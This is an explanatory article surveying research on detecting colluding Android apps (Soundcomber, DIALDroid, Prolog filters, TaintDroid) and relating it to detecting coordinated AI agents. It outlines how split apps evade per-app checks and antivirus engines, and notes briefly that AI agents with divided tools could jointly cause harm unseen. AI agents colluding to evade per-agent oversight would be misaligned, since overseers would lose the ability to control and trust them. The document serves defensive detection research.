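# What research on colluding mobile apps teaches about detecting coordinated AI agents

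## What is app collusion, and why does checking each app alone miss it?

App collusion is an attack in which two or more apps on the same phone communicate to carry out a harmful action that their makers have divided among them. In the usual example, one app can read the owner's contacts but cannot reach the internet, and another can reach the internet but cannot read the contacts. Neither can steal the contacts alone, but the first can pass them to the second, which can send them off the phone. Security researchers have studied such attacks since about 2011, mostly on Android, and have built a range of tools to detect them. Their work is now also relevant to AI agents, because companies run agents in groups with data and tools divided among them, and a group can do harm even when each agent looks harmless.

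### How Android separates apps, and how apps exchange data

Android treats every app as a potential threat and isolates it in a sandbox. It gives each app its own user ID, as if the apps were different people with accounts on a shared computer, and runs each one in its own process. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, then blocks any app from opening another's private files. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* gives the example of app A trying to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, which fails because app A's user ID lacks the necessary privileges.

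A permission is a right to use a protected resource outside the sandbox. The developer lists the permissions an app needs in its manifest, a configuration file that ships with the app. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* separates "normal" permissions, which the system grants automatically at installation because they carry little risk, from "dangerous" ones, such as access to the contacts or the microphone, which the user has to approve in a prompt while the app is running. (Before Android 6.0, according to *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (2017), the user had to accept the whole list at installation or go without the app.) *Detecting malicious collusion between mobile software applications* (Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a classification that lists internet access as normal. So the owner of a current phone has to approve the contacts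 app's access to contacts, but not the weather app's access to the internet.

Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* describes four types of components that make up an app. An activity is a screen the user interacts with. A service runs in the background, for example to play music. A broadcast receiver responds to announcements, such as a low-battery warning. A content provider manages data that other apps can query, such as the phone's contact list. Unusually, Android lets one app start another app's component if the developer has made that component public. A messaging app can therefore use the camera app's photo screen instead of including its own.

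The sandbox prevents apps from doing this directly, so an app hands the system a message called an intent. An explicit intent names the component that should receive it. An implicit intent names only an action, such as sending an image, and the system looks for components whose developers declared in an "intent filter" that they handle that action. An app can also broadcast an intent to every receiver registered for it. Intents carry data as well as requests. Researchers call this message passing inter-component communication (ICC), whether it happens within one app or between two. Bhandari, Ben Jaballah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* that ICC needs no special permission and that developers don't have to tell users about it.

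Apps can also leave data where other apps will find it. Shared preferences are small files of key–value pairs in which an app keeps its settings, and a developer could once make such a file readable by every other app. External storage, such as a memory card, is shared by apps that have permission to read or write to it. Older papers on collusion often discuss both channels, but Android has since restricted them. Since Android 7.0, an app that tries to make a file readable or writable by all apps gets an error, according to the coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. Android 10 then removed apps' direct view of much of external storage. For developers who need to share files, the Android Open Source Project recommends using a content provider instead. Because honest apps depend on exchanging data, Android has changed the available channels but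 still allows the exchange.

All of these are overt channels, meant for carrying data. Two apps can also communicate through a covert channel, which uses something not designed for messages. For example, one app can change the phone's volume setting in a prearranged pattern that the other reads. Covert channels are slower. The fastest one tested in *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* (Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues, 2012) reached about four kilobits a second.

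### Following data through a program

Most of the detection tools look for a path that sensitive data takes through code. A four-line program is enough to introduce their vocabulary:

```
1  book  = read_contacts()
2  note  = "Backup: " + book
3  title = "Weather today"
4  send_to_internet(note)
```

Line 1 is a source, the point where sensitive data enters the program. Line 4 is a sink, where data leaves it. Taint tracking attaches a label, "contacts", to the variable `book` and passes the label to everything the program computes from it. So `note` gets the label at line 2, because its value depends on `book`, while `title` does not. At line 4 a labelled value reaches the sink, and the tracker reports a leak. If line 4 sent `title` instead, the program would have the same source, sink and permissions, but the tracker would report nothing, because the data sent would not depend on the contacts.

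If the program is split into two apps, the contacts app can read the address book and write it to a shared file, and the weather app can read a value from that file and send it to the internet. An analyst who examines only the contacts app can follow the data only as far as the file, and one who examines only the weather app sees a value of unknown origin being sent out. Treating every shared file and every intent as suspect would catch the pair but would also flag many benign apps. Bhandari and colleagues name the heavy use of ICC between benign apps as a main reason why accurate classification is hard. The alternative is to join the two halves of the path. SEI describes taint analysis over a whole set of apps this way, tracing data from each source to every sink it can reach, through intents where necessary.

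### A definition of collusion

Leaks of private data are the best-known case of app collusion, but Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection*, wanted a definition that covered any threat a single malicious app can pose. They list theft of information, theft of money and misuse of a service. To steal money, for example, one app could pass a message to another that can send paid text messages. To misuse a service, one app could relay commands to another that controls some function of the phone.

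Their building blocks are actions, the operations that Android offers to apps, such as recording audio, reading contacts or sending data. Each action *a* requires a set of permissions, pms(*a*). A threat *t* = (*T*, ≤) is a partially ordered set of actions, where *T* contains the actions and ≤ specifies their order only where it matters. For example, a threat might consist of reading the contacts, reading the location and sending both away. The sending must come last, but the two readings can come in either order. Ex(*t*) is the set of all complete orderings that the partial order allows, two in this example. A communication *c* = (*C*, ≤) between apps is also a partially ordered set of actions, typically a send followed by a receive.

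A set *S* of at least two apps is then colluding if the apps together execute a sequence of actions *A* such that

1. some subsequence *A′* of *A* belongs to Ex(*t*) for a known threat *t*, and every app in *S* executes at least one action in *A′*; and
2. some subsequence *C′* of *A* belongs to Ex(*c*) for a known form of inter-app communication *c*.

A subsequence may skip actions, so it makes no difference what else the apps do in between.

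The worked example of Asăvoae and colleagues is the contacts app and the weather app, with shared preferences as the channel. In symbols:

- *T* = {read_contacts, send_file}, with read_contacts < send_file
- *C* = {send_prefs, recv_prefs}, with send_prefs < recv_prefs
- pms(read_contacts) = {contacts} and pms(send_file) = {internet}
- *A* = ⟨read_contacts, send_prefs, recv_prefs, send_file⟩

The contacts app executes the first two actions in *A*, and the weather app executes the last two. The first and last actions form *A′* = ⟨read_contacts, send_file⟩, which is a complete ordering of the threat with one action from each app, so the first condition holds. The middle two form *C′* = ⟨send_prefs, recv_prefs⟩, which satisfies the second condition. If one app had both read the contacts and sent them, the theft would be the same, but the app would be ordinary malware.

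The definition is loose because it never requires the communication to play a part in the theft. For example, the contacts app might read the address book for its own display and pass the weather app only the owner's preferred language, and the weather app might later upload a log of its own errors. The four actions would occur in the same order and both conditions would hold, but no contact would have left the phone. In an experiment in the same paper, Asăvoae and colleagues used a stricter test, which reported collusion only if one app read the phone's location and broadcast that value, and another app received the value and published it.

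Bhandari and colleagues define collusion as a flow of sensitive information between apps. App *a* uses a permission that app *b* lacks to obtain sensitive information ι. Some function of it, *f*(ι), reaches *b*, possibly through other apps, and *b* uses a permission of its own to leak *f*(ι). Under this definition, as in dependency-based detection, a group is colluding if a tracked flow links a source in one member to a sink in another. The definition covers only leaks, not the broader list of threats.

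An app that only forwards the contacts from one app to another performs neither action in *T* above, so the first condition would exclude it. In their 2017 chapter, Asăvoae and colleagues included such apps by making the sending and receiving steps part of the threat itself and requiring each app in the set to communicate with at least one other.

### A fault in the permission model

Marforio, Francillon and Capkun (2011) argue in *Application Collusion Attack on the Permission-Based Security Model* that contacts can leak from a phone without a bug. Their scenario also pairs a weather app with a contacts manager, and it assumes a careful user who would refuse a weather app that requested the contacts or a contacts manager that requested network access. Each app requests only the permissions its stated purpose needs, and the operating system enforces each permission correctly, but the contacts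 still leave the phone.

Marforio and colleagues argue that limiting what each app can reach, one app at a time, does not ensure that the apps are safe together on the same phone. The user approves one app's permissions, *P*(*a*), and separately another's, *P*(*b*). If the two apps communicate, what they can do together depends on the union *P*(*a*) ∪ *P*(*b*), which nobody approved and Android never displayed. Android checks whether the app performing an action may perform it, but has no rule about where the data came from. Because every part works as designed, there is no bug for a software update to fix.

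The same gap also lets data flow into the phone. Marforio and colleagues describe the weather app fetching a phone number from an attacker's server and passing it to the contacts manager, which stores it under a familiar name. When the attacker later calls, the call appears to come from someone the owner knows. Splitting an app in two helps an attacker only where single apps face restrictions worth evading, so Marforio and colleagues considered their attack irrelevant to Apple's iOS, which had no permission-based model at the time.

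One proposed remedy is to show users the combined permissions of all the apps on their phone. This list would be accurate, but on a phone where dozens of apps can reach the internet, it would warn that almost any data might go anywhere, and it is hard to see what a user could do with that warning.

### Two demonstrations

*Wild Android collusions* (2016) identifies Soundcomber as the first documented example of collusion. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues presented it as a proof of concept in *Soundcomber* (2011). It was designed to steal credit card numbers from phone calls using an app that could access the microphone but not the network. Defenders already considered microphone and network access dangerous together, and a system called Kirin could refuse to install any app that asked for both.

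The microphone app poses as a tool such as a voice memo recorder and starts recording whenever the user makes a call. After the call, it runs speech recognition on the opening seconds and compares the words with keywords for known customer service lines. If they match a bank, the app uses a stored profile of that bank's phone menu to find where the caller gives the card number. At one bank, callers press 2, 2 and 1 just before entering it. The app then recovers the digits from speech or from the key tones, which travel faintly from the earpiece to the microphone through the body of the phone. It does all this on the phone, reducing about 94 kilobytes of audio per minute to at most 16 bytes.

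A second app, the Deliverer, has network access but no microphone access. It receives the 16 bytes and sends them to the attacker. Schlegel and colleagues suggest getting it onto the phone by advertising it inside the first app, or by telling the user that the first app needs a helper. Kirin's rule passes both apps because neither requests the forbidden pair of permissions. Schlegel and colleagues write that Android's permission mechanism restricts individual applications, "not the relations between applications". They found that the microphone app could also work without the Deliverer by asking the phone's browser to open a web address containing the card number, although the user may notice the browser window.

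Soundcomber shows that the attack is practical. The small payload matters as much as splitting the attack between apps, because 16 bytes can fit through a very slow covert channel. Researchers built and ran this demonstration themselves, so it is no evidence of how often criminals use such attacks.

A later experiment tested whether commercial virus scanners detect malware that has been split across two apps. Maier, Müller and Protsenko took AndroRAT, an open-source program that gives an outsider remote control of an Android phone, and put its main background service in one app and its user interface in another. They submitted the original and split versions to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines. Bhandari and colleagues report that 15 of 56 engines flagged the original and none flagged the split version.

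This result rests on one malicious program, and 41 of the 56 engines missed even the undivided original. Splitting the program was enough to evade the other 15, but it is unclear how much of that came from dividing the permissions and how much from changing the files. Antivirus engines rely heavily on matching known code, so any substantial repackaging might have lowered the number of detections. Bhandari and colleagues report no comparison with a version that was repackaged but left whole.

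### Collusion, collaboration and the confused deputy

Many legitimate apps exchange data with apps that have different permissions. Asăvoae and colleagues give the example of a picture app and an email app. The user picks a photograph, the picture app places it in a shared file, and the email app sends it. As in the contacts theft, data moves from an app that holds it to an app with an internet connection. This is collaboration because the user asked for the transfer and can see it happen, and the apps' documentation describes it.

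In a third case, the developer of the picture app carelessly leaves all the pictures readable by any app, and a malicious app collects them and sends them away. The picture app takes part in the theft, though nobody designed it to. Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in 1988 as the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of another program. On Android it usually happens when a developer exposes a component that can use a protected resource and forgets to check which app is calling it. *Wild Android collusions* traces the idea of app collusion back to this attack. In collusion, however, the developers on both sides intend the exposure.

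Collusion, collaboration and the confused deputy differ in what the developers intended and what the user knew, but the data may take the same path in all three. Asăvoae and colleagues judge it "practically impossible to formalise" everything that makes an app malicious, including deceptive distribution, missing documentation and hidden functions, so they leave these factors out of their technical definition. The definition therefore applies to all three cases, and anyone who wants to tell them apart must then investigate manually.

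Even "the developer's intention" can be the wrong thing to look for. Many developers embed other companies' advertising libraries, and Asăvoae and colleagues warned in 2016 that copies of such a library in different apps could pass data between sandboxes without the app developers' knowledge. Something similar happened with MoPlus, a software library whose copies coordinated across apps on real phones. In such cases, whoever wrote the library is acting deliberately, and the app developers may be closer to confused deputies.

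### Agents and shared state

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that works on a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web browser, database or email account, reads the result, and chooses the next step. It may also keep notes in a memory. A multi-agent system is a group of agents working on the same or connected tasks. They communicate by exchanging messages or by reading and writing shared state, such as a file store, message board or common memory. One agent might have access to customer records but no way to contact the outside world, while another can send email but has no access to the records.

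## How does static analysis find apps that could collude?

Static analysis examines an app's code and declarations without running the app. An app store or antivirus company can use this method on every file it holds, and *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) describes it as practical for hundreds of thousands of apps. Finding collusion is a much larger job, because an analyst has to examine groups of apps, and the number of groups grows far faster than the number of apps.

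Most researchers have tried to analyse each app once, keep a short summary of it, and compare only the summaries, because a large collection has too many combinations of apps to check one by one. A phone with 30 apps has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, which a computer could check individually. But the 50,174 apps that the security company McAfee supplied for *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* have about 1.26 billion pairs and 21 trillion triples. At one second each, the pairs would take about 40 years to check and the triples more than 600,000 years.

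### From an app to a list of facts

In that paper, Jorge Blasco, Thomas Chen and their colleagues present a fast filter that finds sets of apps with "collusion potential", meaning that the apps have the means to collude. Slower tools or a human analyst then check whether the apps actually collude.

The first step is to reduce each app to an access-send-receive signature made up of three sets: the protected resources the app can use, the channels on which it can send data to other apps, and the channels on which it can receive data from them. Blasco and colleagues extract the signature with an extended version of Androguard, a program for disassembling Android apps. The tool reads the permissions from the manifest and searches the code for calls that broadcast an intent, register a receiver or open a shared preferences file. It then traces backwards through the code to find the name of each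 channel, such as the action named in the intent, because two apps can communicate only if they use the same name. If an app builds the name while running, the tool records the sequence of calls that produces it.

The second step is to write the signature as facts in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The journal version of the paper reproduces some of the facts for a real app, BBC Weather. They include its permission to use the internet and its ability to receive the system's announcement that the network connection has changed. The contacts app and the weather app from the usual example of collusion would yield facts like these, in simplified form:

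```
access(contacts_app, read_contacts).
send(contacts_app, backup_file).
access(weather_app, internet).
receive(weather_app, backup_file).
```

Android has too many permissions for anyone to write a rule about every combination, so Blasco and colleagues sort them into four abilities. In Android 4.3, 35 permissions gave access to sensitive information, 12 let an app send information off the device, 3 let it spend the owner's money, and 39 let it control services on the phone. The rules for information theft then look roughly like this, where `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `A \= B` means that A and B are different apps:

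```
sensitive_info(A)      :- access(A, read_contacts).
information_outside(B) :- access(B, internet).
communicate(A, B, Ch)  :- send(A, Ch), receive(B, Ch), A \= B.

information_collusion(A, B) :-
    sensitive_info(A),
    information_outside(B),
    communicate(A, B, Ch).
```

Suppose an analyst asks Prolog for every pair that satisfies the last rule. Prolog looks for an app with sensitive information and finds the contacts app, because it has the `read_contacts` permission. It looks for an app that can send information out and finds the weather app. It then looks for a channel on which the contacts app sends and the weather app receives, and finds `backup_file`. All three conditions hold, so Prolog reports the pair. It does not report the reverse pair, because the weather app has no access to the contacts and sends nothing to the contacts app.

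Like the formal definition of collusion, the rule does not require the contacts themselves to pass through the file. The rules also leave out the order in which the apps act, as Asăvoae and colleagues acknowledge when they describe an early version of the filter.

Other rules cover theft of money and misuse of services. For example, an app that can send paid text messages is suspect if it receives messages from an app with an internet connection, because an attacker's server could send it commands through the connected app. To find longer chains, Blasco and colleagues wrote a recursive rule, in which app A reaches app C if A can send to app B and B reaches C. The rule keeps a list of the apps already in the chain to stop the search from looping.

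### Eleven test apps and fifty thousand real ones

To test the rules, Blasco and colleagues wrote eleven apps, nine of which formed three colluding groups. In the first, one app searched the phone's storage for documents and passed them to another to upload. The second was a small botnet, in which one app relayed commands from an attacker's server to three others that could send text messages, steal contacts or stop tasks that were running. The third group sent the owner's contacts to the internet through an intermediary app. The other two apps were benign. One displayed documents, and the other received text and sent it to a server.

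The rules identified every colluding group, including the one with the intermediary, but they also flagged eight benign cases. One was the document thief paired with the innocent document viewer, although the two only exchanged information. Many of the false positives came from Android's general-purpose intents for viewing or sending something, which a great many apps can both send and receive.

An analyst could check eight false alarms on one phone, but not the equivalent number for an app store. Blasco and colleagues therefore removed some of the channels before running the filter on the McAfee collection, starting with external storage. Up to 40% of the apps could both read and write to it, and the tool could not identify which files they used, so it would have treated some 20,000 apps as all connected to one another. That would have produced about 200 million pairs from this channel alone.

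They also removed 1,154 kinds of intent. Of these, 253 were announcements that only the operating system can send. Another 693 were used in practice to contact a particular well-known app, such as Facebook or Dropbox. Blasco and colleagues found many of these by dividing the number of apps that send an intent by the number that can receive it, and dropped any intent with a ratio of five or more. The other 208 were for everyday tasks such as opening a document. They reasoned that Android usually asks the user to choose an app for these tasks, which would spoil a secret transfer.

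These removals make sense for honest apps, but Blasco and colleagues published the full list of removed intents, so an attacker can learn which channels are safe to use. The researchers acknowledge that apps could collude unnoticed on any channel the tool does not track. External storage looks like the most serious omission. The intermediary in their own test set used it to pass on the stolen contacts, so the version of the filter that ran on 50,174 apps would have missed this transfer, which the original version tracked.

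Blasco and colleagues' method was fast. On an ordinary PC, extracting a signature took about four seconds for an app with 9.5 megabytes of code, and each app needs this only once. A query about an app with no potential partners took 30 milliseconds on average, and the slowest query for pairs took 216 milliseconds. At that rate, searching the whole collection for pairs would take about three hours at most. Searching for triples took longer, and they did not look for larger groups because they thought an attacker would struggle to get more than three apps onto the same phone. The filter cleared at least 70% of the apps in each part of the collection, leaving many thousands to examine more closely.

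### Tracking the data once per app

The Prolog filter can show that two apps are able to communicate. Checking whether sensitive data passes between them requires tracing it through the code, which takes minutes per app. DIALDroid, the tool presented in *Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017), does this tracing only once for each app, however many apps it is paired with. It finds the two halves of a possible leak separately and then joins them.

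DIALDroid uses taint tracking, with an existing tracker called FlowDroid as its base, and goes through each app in two steps with different sources and sinks:

1. The sources are Android functions that return sensitive data, such as the phone's location, and the sinks are calls that send an intent. A path from one to the other is an *exit leak*, which means that sensitive data leaves the app in a message.
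2. The sources are calls that read an incoming intent, and the sinks are functions that send data to the outside, for example to a web address, a text message or a log. A path here is an *entry leak*, which means that data arriving in a message goes on to leave the app.

If the contacts app and the weather app communicated by intent, the contacts app would have an exit leak and the weather app an entry leak. DIALDroid can find each leak by analyzing that app alone. It stores the leaks in a database, along with each app's permissions, its intent filters and the details of the intents it sends.

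A database query then compares each intent's action, category and data type with each filter, as Android does when it delivers an implicit intent. If an intent from an exit leak fits a filter that leads to an entry leak, the two half-paths form a path from a source in one app to a sink in the other. Each item of data in an intent has a name, and the query also checks that this name appears in the receiving app's half of the path.

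Let *N* be the number of apps and *m* the number with an exit leak. Taint tracking takes *N* runs. Matching takes at most *m* × *N* comparisons, written O(*mN*), because an app that never puts sensitive data into an intent cannot be the sender. In the worst case, *m* equals *N* and no comparisons are avoided, but Bosu and colleagues found that *m* was 28 times smaller than *N*. For their collection of 110,150 apps, this reduces about 12 billion ordered pairs to about 430 million. If the share of leaky apps stays the same, the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the number of apps. The method still saves a lot of time, because each comparison is a quick database look-up and the slow step, taint tracking, grows only in proportion to *N*.

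Bosu and colleagues ran the taint tracking for all 110,150 apps on four virtual machines. It took 6,340 hours of computing time, or about three and a half minutes per app. The matching took 82 minutes.

DIALDroid sacrifices some accuracy to reach these times. If the tracker did not finish an app within five minutes, DIALDroid reran it with a faster, cruder setting, and stopped after 20 minutes. It completed 83.6% of the apps at the precise setting and 10.7% at the crude one. The remaining 5.7%, more than 6,000 apps, went unexamined. The failure rate was highest among known malware, at 9.8%, and an attacker could presumably raise it further by writing code that is slow to analyse.

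When DIALDroid could not work out an intent, its underlying software library sometimes returned a wildcard that matches any filter. Bosu and colleagues took another shortcut by discarding these matches, citing an earlier finding that 95% of the resulting links are impossible. This prevents many false alarms but misses any colluding app whose intent the tool cannot work out.

### How DIALDroid compared with other tools

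Bosu and colleagues compared DIALDroid with two alternatives on small test apps with 24 leaks between them. Like DIALDroid, COVERT analyses each app only once, but it builds a formal model of the apps and searches the model for violations of security rules. ApkCombiner merges two apps into one, and a tracker called IccTA then follows data through the merged app. Bosu and colleagues also timed all three approaches on 57 apps from Google Play.

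| Tool | Leaks found (of 24) | False alarms | Time for 57 real apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIALDroid | 22 | 0 | 6.1 hours |
| COVERT | 11 | 323 | crashed after 26 hours |
| IccTA with ApkCombiner | 3 | no fair count | 203 hours, for 31% of the pairs |

COVERT's false alarms came from pairing apps whose intents and filters do not match. IccTA's low score is mostly due to ApkCombiner, which failed to merge 62% of the test pairs. Since IccTA processed so few pairs, its false-alarm count would mean little.

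DIALDroid did less well with indirect routes. In nine of the test pairs, the receiving app obtained data that it had no permission to get itself. DIALDroid reported five of these and missed cases in which the data passed through an intermediate component with the same permissions as the source. It did find two chains of three components elsewhere in the test set. A more basic limit is that it follows only intents. If the contacts app left the contacts in a shared file, DIALDroid would record no exit leak, but the Prolog rules would catch the pair.

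DIALDroid's lack of false alarms did not extend to real apps. Bosu and colleagues read the code of ten app pairs that it had flagged in its large-scale run and found that five of the receiving apps declared that they accepted kinds of data their code could not process.

### Why merging apps did not scale

*Boosting Static Security Analysis of Android Apps through Code Instrumentation* (Li, 2016) explains how IccTA and ApkCombiner work. Their big advantage is that they let analysts reuse tools designed for single apps.

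An ordinary taint tracker can't follow data through an intent, because Android delivers the intent and the sender's code never calls the receiver directly. IccTA rewrites the code to add the missing call. Where one component starts another with `startActivity(i)`, IccTA substitutes a call to a helper function that creates the receiving component, passes it the intent `i` and runs its methods. The tracker can then follow the data between the components as if they were one program.

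ApkCombiner extends this to two apps by merging their code and manifests into a single file. When both apps contain a class, or unit of code, with the same name, ApkCombiner drops one copy if the contents are identical. If they differ, as they might with two versions of the same library, it renames one and corrects every reference to it. The merged app does not have to run, since the tracker only reads it.

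Li considers the approach scalable, but is referring to the dozens of apps on a single phone. It is slow even at that scale. Li's timings are roughly 18 seconds plus a quarter of a second per kilobyte of code, so merging two apps with a megabyte of code between them would take more than four minutes. Blasco and colleagues cite an average of three minutes per pair, with success in 88% of pairs. At three minutes each, the 435 pairs on a phone with 30 apps would take most of a day, and the pairs in the McAfee collection would take about 7,000 years.

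Taint tracking still has to run on every merged pair. In a collection of 57 apps, each app belongs to 56 pairs, so its code may go through the same computationally intensive analysis 56 times, whereas DIALDroid analyses it once. ApkCombiner also managed to merge only 501 of the 1,596 possible pairs in that comparison. Asăvoae and colleagues reserve merging for inspecting the few pairs that a filter has already picked out.

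### Scoring a pair by its permissions

A rule-based filter needs an expert to write its rules. Asăvoae and colleagues also built a statistical filter, which uses data about known apps to estimate how suspicious a set of permissions is. It gives a set of apps the score *L*<sub>τ</sub> × *L*<sub>com</sub>, where *L*<sub>τ</sub> stands for the likelihood of a threat and *L*<sub>com</sub> is 1 if the apps communicate and 0 otherwise.

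To find *L*<sub>τ</sub>, the filter first estimates how common the set's combination of permissions is. Let *y<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if any app in the set has permission *j* and 0 otherwise, and let λ<sub>*j*</sub> be the probability of finding that permission. Then

*P*(*Y*) = ∏<sub>*j*</sub> λ<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*y<sub>j</sub>*</sup> (1 − λ<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>1 − *y<sub>j</sub>*</sup>  and  *L*<sub>τ</sub> = ln(1/*P*(*Y*)),

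which Asăvoae and colleagues then rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The rarer the combination, the higher the score. With invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.9 for internet access and 0.05 for sending text messages, and ignore all other permissions. A pair with internet access alone has *P* = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and an unscaled score of 0.16. A pair with both permissions has *P* = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and a score of 3.1. The model is a "naive" Bayesian one because it multiplies the probabilities as if apps requested each permission independently of the others.

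Rare permissions are not always dangerous, so the estimate of λ includes a correction:

λ̂<sub>*j*</sub> = (Σ*y<sub>j</sub>* + α<sub>*j*</sub>) / (*N* + α<sub>*j*</sub> + β<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here *N* is the number of apps in the training data and α<sub>*j*</sub> is always 1. The value of β<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 for a harmless permission, *N* for a critical one and 2*N* for the most critical. If half of all apps request a permission, the formula gives about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6 for these three levels. The filter thus treats a dangerous permission as rarer than it is, which raises the score of any set that has it.

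Asăvoae and colleagues had no real examples of collusion, so their training data consisted of more than 9,000 malicious and more than 9,000 clean apps that experts had classified individually. They argued that single apps were a suitable substitute because they knew of no evidence that colluding apps pose different threats from single ones.

Asăvoae and colleagues then tried the filter on 240 pairs of apps. It caught 114 of the 120 colluding pairs and flagged 7 of the 120 clean ones. They caution that these good results "could be due to a bias of the validation sample towards the methodology". They also set the threshold, 0.55, at the value that best separated these same 240 pairs, so the result is bound to overstate the filter's accuracy somewhat.

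On another set of 14 purpose-built apps, with a threshold of 0.50, the filter found only two of the four colluding groups and raised five false alarms. It missed one group because the program it used to detect communication did not cover shared preferences. In the other group it missed, one app read the phone's location and another sent it to the internet, but the pair scored only 0.47. This shows that a filter that looks for unusual combinations of permissions can easily overlook a theft that needs only ordinary ones. In one of the groups it did find, the filter could not connect the app that read the contacts with the one that sent them to the internet, because it examined only pairs and the contacts travelled through a third app.

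Even the favourable result would be hard to use in an app store. If the filter flagged clean pairs at the test rate of 7 in 120 across the 1.26 billion pairs in the McAfee collection, it would raise about 73 million false alarms. Real pairs may well differ from the test pairs, but requiring that the apps be able to communicate would not reduce the number much. Asăvoae and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 84.4% of non-colluding apps could communicate with others by intent.

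### Model checking the pairs that remain

For pairs that pass the filters, Asăvoae and colleagues proposed model checking, a method that explores every state a simplified program can reach and looks for a forbidden sequence of events. They used a formal framework called K to define what Android's low-level instructions do, along with system services such as sending a broadcast. A full simulation would have far too many states, so they replaced concrete values with a graph of which values depend on which. A model checker called Maude then recorded the sensitive operations in each possible run. It reported collusion only if one app published the same location that the other had read.

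They tested this on two pairs of apps with the same sender, which read the location and broadcast it. One receiver published the location on the internet, while the other received it but published something else. The model checker distinguished the two pairs and, for the colluding one, printed the steps by which the location leaked. The Prolog rules cannot make this distinction, since both receivers can take in the location and both can publish.

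The simplified model had only eight states, and the check took less than a second. But the apps were tiny, and Asăvoae and colleagues had translated the apps' code into the framework by hand. They had not yet covered the full instruction set, tried larger apps, or proved that collusion in the simplified model always means collusion in the original code. They showed that such a check can work, but they were still some way from a tool that an app store could use.

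### Tests by the makers of the tools

Nearly all these scores come from apps that a tool's own developers wrote or selected. Blasco and colleagues had little choice, because they knew of no colluding apps outside the laboratory when they designed their test. They also couldn't be certain that an existing app was not colluding, even if it came from a reputable store.

Researchers who create their own test apps tend to include the attacks they had in mind when they built the tool. Asăvoae and colleagues explain that the Prolog rules missed none of the colluding groups among their 14 apps because the apps communicated only in ways that the rules could identify. Finding every group in such a test confirms that the program works as intended, but doesn't show how many real colluders it would miss.

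IccTA's results give some idea of the size of the effect. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real leaks that it finds. Li reports 96.6% for both on 31 tests of leaks within single apps, but Li's team had written 22 of those tests. When Bosu and colleagues ran IccTA on 44 such tests from three collections, its precision was 83.7% and its recall 81.4%. In their comparison on leaks between apps, IccTA found only three, all in the collection from its own developers. Bosu and colleagues had a rival tool, DIALDroid, to promote, but they do not seem to have treated IccTA unfairly, since it did about as well overall as DIALDroid on the single-app tests.

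DIALDroid's score of 22 out of 24 is more convincing than most because other researchers wrote the test apps. But nine of the 24 leaks came from a collection whose makers had not described any leaks between apps. Bosu and colleagues identified those nine themselves, and DIALDroid found all of them. They have since released a benchmark of 30 real apps from Google Play, which they compiled by checking DIALDroid's detections by hand, so it cannot contain a leak that DIALDroid overlooked.

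Blasco and Chen tried to ease the shortage of examples with a program that generates colluding apps. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020), a survey, explains that the program assembles working Android apps from templates and code snippets, with variations the user can configure. This produces many more apps than anyone could write by hand, but they contain only the techniques that somebody put into the templates.

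### Static tools since 2020

In the more recent *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*, Elish, Cai and colleagues (2020) analyse the data flow between two apps and give each pair a risk level, instead of only flagging it or not. These levels help an analyst with thousands of flagged pairs decide where to begin. Bosu and colleagues had called for such a ranking.

Other researchers have tried to find more of the links between components. *RAICC* (2020) deals with "atypical" inter-component communication, in which an app starts another component through a function whose main purpose is something else. A tool that searches only for the standard calls will miss these links. The MoPlus library, whose copies coordinated across apps on real phones, used such a link when it handed an intent to Android's alarm service, which sent the intent after a delay.

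*SIAT* (2020) still lists the older tools ApkCombiner and COVERT among static tools that analyse several apps together. It also lists JITANA, which can analyse multiple apps at the same time, and MR-Droid, which maps the interactions between components to assess threats between apps.

All of these tools need to read the code, and developers have ways to prevent that. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* lists obfuscation, which makes code deliberately hard to follow, and dynamic code loading, in which an app fetches part of its program while running. Apps can also call a function by name and build that name at run time, but DIALDroid can resolve calls by name only if the name appears in the code as fixed text. The 2026 review suggests combining static analysis with observation of running apps, for example by observing a few apps to learn what a behaviour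 looks like and then searching for it statically in many more.

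## What does monitoring at run time catch, and which channels does it miss?

Dynamic analysis examines what an app does while it runs, so it can help when obfuscation makes the code hard to read. An obfuscated app that steals contacts must still request them from the phone, and a modified version of Android can record the request and what follows. The record shows which messages the app did send, not just which it might send, but it covers only what happened during the test. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) cites a finding that automated tests exercise about 40% of an app's possible paths on average, and 1% in the worst case.

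Two early tools took opposite approaches. TaintDroid follows sensitive data from app to app. XManDroid ignores the data and controls which apps may communicate.

### TaintDroid: labels that travel with the data

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of Android that performs taint tracking on a working phone. The system, first published in 2010, was meant to show owners what individual apps do with private data. It was not designed specifically for collusion, but the labels it puts on data pass from one app to another, so it can follow a theft that two apps carry out together.

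TaintDroid stores 32 extra bits with each variable, one for each kind of sensitive information, such as location or contacts. If τ(*v*) is the set of labels on variable *v*, the main rules are:

- for a copy, *a* = *b*: τ(*a*) ← τ(*b*)
- for a calculation, *a* = *b* + *c*: τ(*a*) ← τ(*b*) ∪ τ(*c*)
- for a constant, *a* = 5: τ(*a*) ← ∅

A text that combines a friend's name with the phone's location therefore has both labels, and a variable loses its labels when the program overwrites it with a constant.

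Suppose the contacts app sends the address book to the weather app in an intent:

1. Android returns the address book, and TaintDroid labels it "contacts".
2. The contacts app joins and reformats the entries. TaintDroid applies its rules to each instruction, so the results keep the label.
3. The app puts the result in a message, and TaintDroid gives the message the union of all the labels on its contents.
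4. The weather app opens the message. Every value it reads from the message gets the message's labels.
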